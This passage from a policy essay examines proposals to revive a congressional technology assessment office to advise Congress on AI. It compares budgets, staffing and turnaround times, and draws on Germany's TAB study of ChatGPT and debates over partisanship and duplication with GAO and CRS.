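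This plan's advantage is that the team already exists. It would also address a concern that several people raised with the National Academy of Public Administration in 2019, that assessments would lose out because the same staff also carried out audits. The draft would require the GAO to list the STAA separately in its budget requests, so Congress could more easily see whether the team was getting enough money. But the GAO could still assign staff to both kinds of work, and a deep cut to the GAO's budget could still affect the team.

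The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's second, smaller proposal, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a science and technology adviser for Congress, with a deputy. One of the two would come from the CRS and the other from the STAA. They would direct members' questions to the right experts, hold monthly off-the-record briefings and do some research when no existing office covered a question. This resembles the advisory office that the academy recommended in 2019. But the Speaker and the president pro tempore would choose the adviser together. Both normally belong to their chamber's majority party, so a party that controls both chambers, as Democrats will in January, could fill the post alone.

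Graves and Schuman considered three options in 2020: strengthening the STAA, reviving the OTA with new rules, or doing both. They favored doing both, with each office developing its own specialties. They also wanted a new OTA to work faster, serve ordinary members, cover ethics and give more attention to economics and market-based solutions. The 2023 bill covered speed and service to ordinary members but had no specific provisions on ethics, economics or market-based solutions.

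Having two offices would protect Congress against losing all its technology advice in a single budget fight. It would also revive the complaint about duplication that Congress used to justify closing the OTA in 1995, and requiring the offices to coordinate would only partly address it. Schuman still wants an independent office with its own line in the budget, but he told Duffany in 2025 that it was hard to imagine Congress creating one under the circumstances. The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a temporary panel on how Congress works, also recommended both a renamed OTA and making the STAA permanent in law.

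### What each budget would buy

The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's dollars. Divided by 143 permanent positions, that comes to about $315,000 a position. The figure is well above an average salary because the budget also paid for contractors and advisory panels. It gives a rough idea of what each proposed sum could support:

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Permanent staff at $315,000 each |
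|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Requests to restart the OTA | About 19 |
| $13.4 million | Draft Tech FUTURES Act | About 43 |
| $45 million | The OTA's final budget in today's dollars | About 143 |
| $100 million | Graves's estimate for an equivalent office today | About 317 |

The STAA already had 166 people in 2024, so $13.4 million would cover only about a quarter of them at this rate. The GAO would have to pay for the rest from its general budget, as it does now.

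Graves told Transformer that an equivalent of the OTA would now cost closer to $100 million. If the office kept 143 permanent staff, that would be about $700,000 a position, so he is presumably assuming a larger office, more expensive experts or both. He also said the office would have to adapt to a Congress that does less of its work through committees. Serving hundreds of individual members takes more people than serving a few dozen committee chairs. Still, $100 million would be only about an eighth of the GAO's current budget. Kosar thinks the real obstacle is that voters already believe Congress has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

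Takano has described the $6 million as money to begin rebuilding the office, and it would pay for too few staff to answer many questions easily within the new bill's deadline. If each of the 535 members asked one question a year and each answer took one person two full weeks, the office would need about 21 people working all year to complete the 1,070 weeks of work, but it would have 19.

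## Would an AI assessment office be too slow, and would Congress use it?

Some of the sharpest critics of the old OTA want Congress to have a similar office. Grant Tudor and Justin Warner, who proposed a Congressional Futures Office in 2019, welcomed the House's attempt that year to fund the OTA but doubted that an agency designed in 1972 would fix Congress's current problems. Their first objection was that the OTA's assessments often took years, which they thought was too long for members to wait to understand a new technology. Their example was a digital currency that Facebook had just announced and planned to launch early the next year.

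### Studies that outlast the models

The objection that an assessment office would be too slow is stronger for AI, because leading companies now replace their models within months, while a full OTA assessment took 18 to 24 months. Suppose, for example, that on June 15, 2026, a House committee asked whether Congress should require AI companies to test their models before release, and that each leading company replaces its best model every five months.

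| Product | Delivery | Replacements per company since the request | What would still hold | What would be missing or out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week answer | June 29, 2026 | Probably none | Summary of current law and published test results | New evidence and most outside review |
| Six-month study | Mid-December 2026 | One | Comparison of who could run the tests and what they can detect | Results for the models on sale in June |
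| Full assessment | December 2027 to June 2028 | Three or four | Analysis of liability, costs and who should run the tests | Most results for particular models, and possibly the description of current law |

The committee would learn little from the full assessment about whether the newest model was dangerous, but the assessment could help members design a testing rule. They would have to decide whether companies, a government agency or outside firms should run the tests, and who should pay if a model passed and then caused harm. Those questions change more slowly than the models, although staff would have to revisit them if the tests stopped working on newer systems.

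The six-month study would arrive less than three weeks before the current Congress ends, and a new chair from the other party would inherit it. Only the two-week answer would give the members who requested it much time to use it.

But committees did not always have to wait for the OTA's final reports. Peter Blair, the former assistant director, told Statecraft that by the time the office closed, its staff were trying to split off narrower questions that they could answer quickly. In the late 1980s, after the OTA's first report for the debate on the Clean Air Act, committee staff from both parties kept coming back with questions, such as how a provision would affect a particular state. OTA staff could help because they had already done the longer study.

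A new office could also prepare for AI debates by starting studies early. Blair said the OTA began studying competition in the electricity industry partly because its staff and Board expected trouble. Utilities were warning that the power system would break down, and the OTA found that it would not if the government introduced competition carefully. But somebody would have to choose the new office's topics, and Russell Peterson lost the Board's support in the 1970s by drawing up his own list.

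### Germany's ten-week study of ChatGPT

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, still has an equivalent of the OTA, called TAB, which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run since 1990. On February 10, 2023, a Bundestag committee asked TAB to study ChatGPT and similar systems, particularly in education, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The committee published the result on April 21, ten weeks after the request and less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Five days later it held a public session with experts, as TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) announced.

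Albrecht (2023) says in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that he had no time to commission reports from outside experts, as TAB usually does. Instead, he searched the literature, held two online workshops with technology assessment specialists and attended public events about ChatGPT. Because there was little academic research on ChatGPT's social effects, he relied more than usual on social networks and online media. He wanted to collect knowledge and critical questions as fast as possible, and put less weight on having settled scientific evidence.

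Albrecht found that these systems could partly automate writing and programming, including in industries that earlier computer technology had hardly affected. But they often produced false statements in fluent prose without sources, which made errors hard to catch. People also tend to accept a machine's output uncritically. In schools, teachers hoped for relief from routine work but worried about cheating and lost skills. He also warned that development was concentrating in a few wealthy companies while public research institutions mattered less.

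OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, about a month into the study. Albrecht covered it, but OpenAI had published no technical details, so his table of leading models has question marks for its size and training data. The table soon went out of date, but his warnings about false statements and uncritical users would still help a legislator today.

The study shows that a parliamentary office can produce a broad, usable report on AI in ten weeks. It contains few policy options, though, because Albrecht thought the technology was too new and concentrated on identifying questions for further work. TAB was also already monitoring AI in education, and the first workshop took place nine days before the committee's formal request. A new American office would have no such earlier work to build on in its first year.

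TAB's managers considered the study a success. They said in the annual report for 2023 that it had encouraged them to offer short studies on urgent topics alongside the full ones. TAB began another short study, on nuclear fusion, that December and planned to finish it by March.

### What a two-week answer gives up

The deadline in H.R. 10946 would give staff a fifth of the time Albrecht had. They would not have time to assemble a panel of experts with opposing views, and any outside reviewers would have a few days at most. On the testing question, one analyst might have to decide within a week how far to trust the companies' own results. If that analyst overlooked a serious critic, no panel would be there to point it out.

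Staff could reduce the risk by saying where experts disagree and by relying on research that outsiders have already reviewed. But there may be little research to use for a new AI system, as Albrecht found.

In *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, a 2019 Cato Unbound debate, Kevin Kosar suggested that a new OTA spend more time on consultations and less on long studies. Blair wants a mix of the two, with full assessments reserved for major changes in technology. Blair's approach looks safer for AI, because an office that did only quick work would soon run out of its own research to draw on.

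### Would members use it?

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists thinks demand is a harder problem than trust. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that scientific advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient. Advice is credible when people trust the evidence behind it, legitimate when they think the process was fair to everyone with a stake, and salient when it helps them with a decision at the time they face it. In 2003 Cash and colleagues reported that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others".

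Outside reviewers made an OTA report more credible, and a panel of people with opposing views made it more legitimate, but both took time. Leaving out recommendations helped the office keep the trust of both parties, but a member who had to vote the next day might have wanted a plainer answer. In her Federation of American Scientists essay, Goldman argues that the OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Like Blair, she links its closure to how few members used it.

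Committee staff used the OTA heavily during the Clean Air Act debate, so "never" is too strong. But Betsy Wright Hawkings, who spent most of her 25 years in Congress as a chief of staff, supports Goldman's point about ordinary members. She wrote in the Cato Unbound debate that most of them did not know the office existed. In the same debate, William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argued that neutrality had left the OTA with few enemies but no defenders, and that it might have survived with one party's backing if it had been less neutral. Relying on one party would have been risky in 1995, when control of Congress had just changed hands.

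Most members of Congress who knew the OTA thought its work was first-rate, but saving it could mean cutting their own staff or their committees' staff instead. The American Physical Society (1995), in its president's letter about the OTA, called this a "tragedy of the commons". A revived office that answered any member's questions within two weeks would give more members a personal stake in it, though perhaps not enough to put it ahead of their own employees.

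Tudor and Warner see a deeper problem in Congress's cuts to the staff and weakening of the committees that would use expert advice. The National Academy of Public Administration ran into this problem in 2019 while studying Congress's technology advice. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that some congressional staffers told the academy's researchers they were too busy to talk. The academy interviewed 127 people, including 24 current congressional staffers and one sitting member, Bill Foster.

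To help busy people in Congress, Tudor and Warner proposed that experts analyze draft bills quickly and explain new developments when members call. Congress already asks the GAO informally for some of this help. Supporters of a revival also accept that advisers alone are not enough. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), Zach Graves, Daniel Schuman, Kosar and others asked congressional leaders in November for $20 million to restart the OTA and substantially more money for committees and members' offices.

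Germany's TAB, which assesses technology for the Bundestag, offers some evidence that legislators will use such an office. By its own count, TAB presented its results to committees six times in 2023, and the full Bundestag debated two of its reports. Those figures show that legislators discussed the work, but not whether it changed any laws.

### The duplication argument and the 2019 attempt

The old claim that other agencies could do the OTA's job helped defeat the most serious recent attempt to revive it. In 2019 the House backed $6 million for the office, but Senate appropriators offered it nothing, saying they were waiting for the academy's report. They did give the GAO money to expand its technology team.

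The academy released its report in November. The panel thought an office like the OTA would be a strong source of advice, but hard to set up and vulnerable to the kind of politics that had closed the original. It recommended building up the GAO and the CRS and adding a science adviser. At the release, Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Mark Takano, said it was not the academy's job to decide what Congress could defend. He argued that an office with a bipartisan board and regular users would be easier to defend than a lone adviser.

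Members of the House science committee questioned panel member Michael McCord on December 5. According to *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), an article on Representative Sean Casten's website, McCord said Congress's repeated failure to agree on restoring the OTA was "part of the equation". This reasoning was partly circular, because Congress had asked whether it needed a new agency, and the panel counted Congress's failure to create one as a reason against it.

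Schuman and Graves had published a reply, *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report on S&T Policy Assessment and Resources* (2019), the day before. In a passage quoted in the article on Casten's website, they objected that the academy had ignored how a legislative agency's governance could protect its analysts. The OTA's board had shielded the office's staff from attacks and given it supporters in both parties. The academy's report gave reluctant senators a reason to refuse the $6 million, but they might have refused it anyway.

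How much a new office would duplicate existing work depends on the service. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) lists the CRS as the current provider of quick answers, which it defines as taking between an hour and three weeks. The two-week answers in H.R. 10946 fall within that range, so they would add something only if the new staff knew more about AI than CRS staff do or could draw on deeper studies of their own.

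For those deeper studies, the GAO is the main alternative to a revived OTA. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the GAO had produced 18 technology assessments in 17 years by 2019, and that the academy's interviewees disagreed about whether they were as good as the OTA's. The GAO has since become much more productive, so critics now focus on its culture. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* praises the GAO team's progress but describes the agency as bureaucratic and risk-averse. Blair, who is loyal to the old model, says the GAO has not matched the OTA's peer review or its use of outside advisers. If he is right, Congress could change the GAO's procedures, which would be cheaper than opening another agency.

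### Could one party take it over?

Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the House science committee in 2019, had been in Congress when the OTA closed. He told the December hearing that many Republicans of that time believed the office had strayed from its nonpartisan purpose. In the Cato debate, Rinehart quoted Graves, who favors a revival, as worrying that a new office might become politicized because most of the OTA's supporters were Democrats.

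The evenly split board is the main protection. A majority of its 12 members would need at least one vote from each party, so neither party could direct the office alone. But either party could block a decision if its members voted together, and Tudor and Warner expected such gridlock. They wanted an independent director to run the office and a joint committee to nominate the director and provide basic oversight. The director could act faster than a board but would have fewer powerful members to call on when a study angered someone.

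Goldman's history of the OTA suggests a compromise in which the Board votes on studies and reports but does not choose staff or advisory panels. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the Board's Republican vice chair had quit and Congress had cut the budget, but the office won trust after the Board made this change. However, Blair told Statecraft that the parties are now further apart than in the 1990s, and he doubts that both would respect the same analysis.

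Even with a good procedure, a finding can help one side. Foster, a physicist, told the 2019 hearing that when he explains why some missile defense systems cannot work, people hear a partisan argument. If an AI office found that companies' safety tests were unreliable, supporters of mandatory outside testing would quote the finding, and their opponents might accuse the staff of bias. The American Physical Society's letter describes a better outcome, in which people on opposite sides of a debate cited the same OTA report because they accepted its facts.

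### Could it hire anyone good enough?

AI companies' higher pay would make recruiting hard. At the old office's cost per position, the $20 million in the November letter would pay for about 63 people, and fewer if the office paid more to attract AI specialists. Transformer reports that Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual civil service pay limits. Congress could do something similar, but it would have to defend the salaries to voters.

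Tudor and Warner would avoid much of the problem by hiring fewer specialists and building networks of outside experts whom a small staff could consult quickly. The OTA did some of this with contractors and temporary recruits. Its permanent employees also had less job protection than civil servants, so the office could change its staff as topics changed. But many experts on advanced AI work for the companies that Congress wants to regulate, so the staff would need to know enough themselves to recognize a self-serving answer.

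Without laboratories of its own, the office would mostly judge tests that other people had run, which takes less specialized skill than building the models. At a hearing in 2005, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, asked Blair why Congress needed an office when members could get advice directly from scientists. Blair replied that Rohrabacher needed the equivalent of a house inspector, someone independent who could check what everyone else was telling him.
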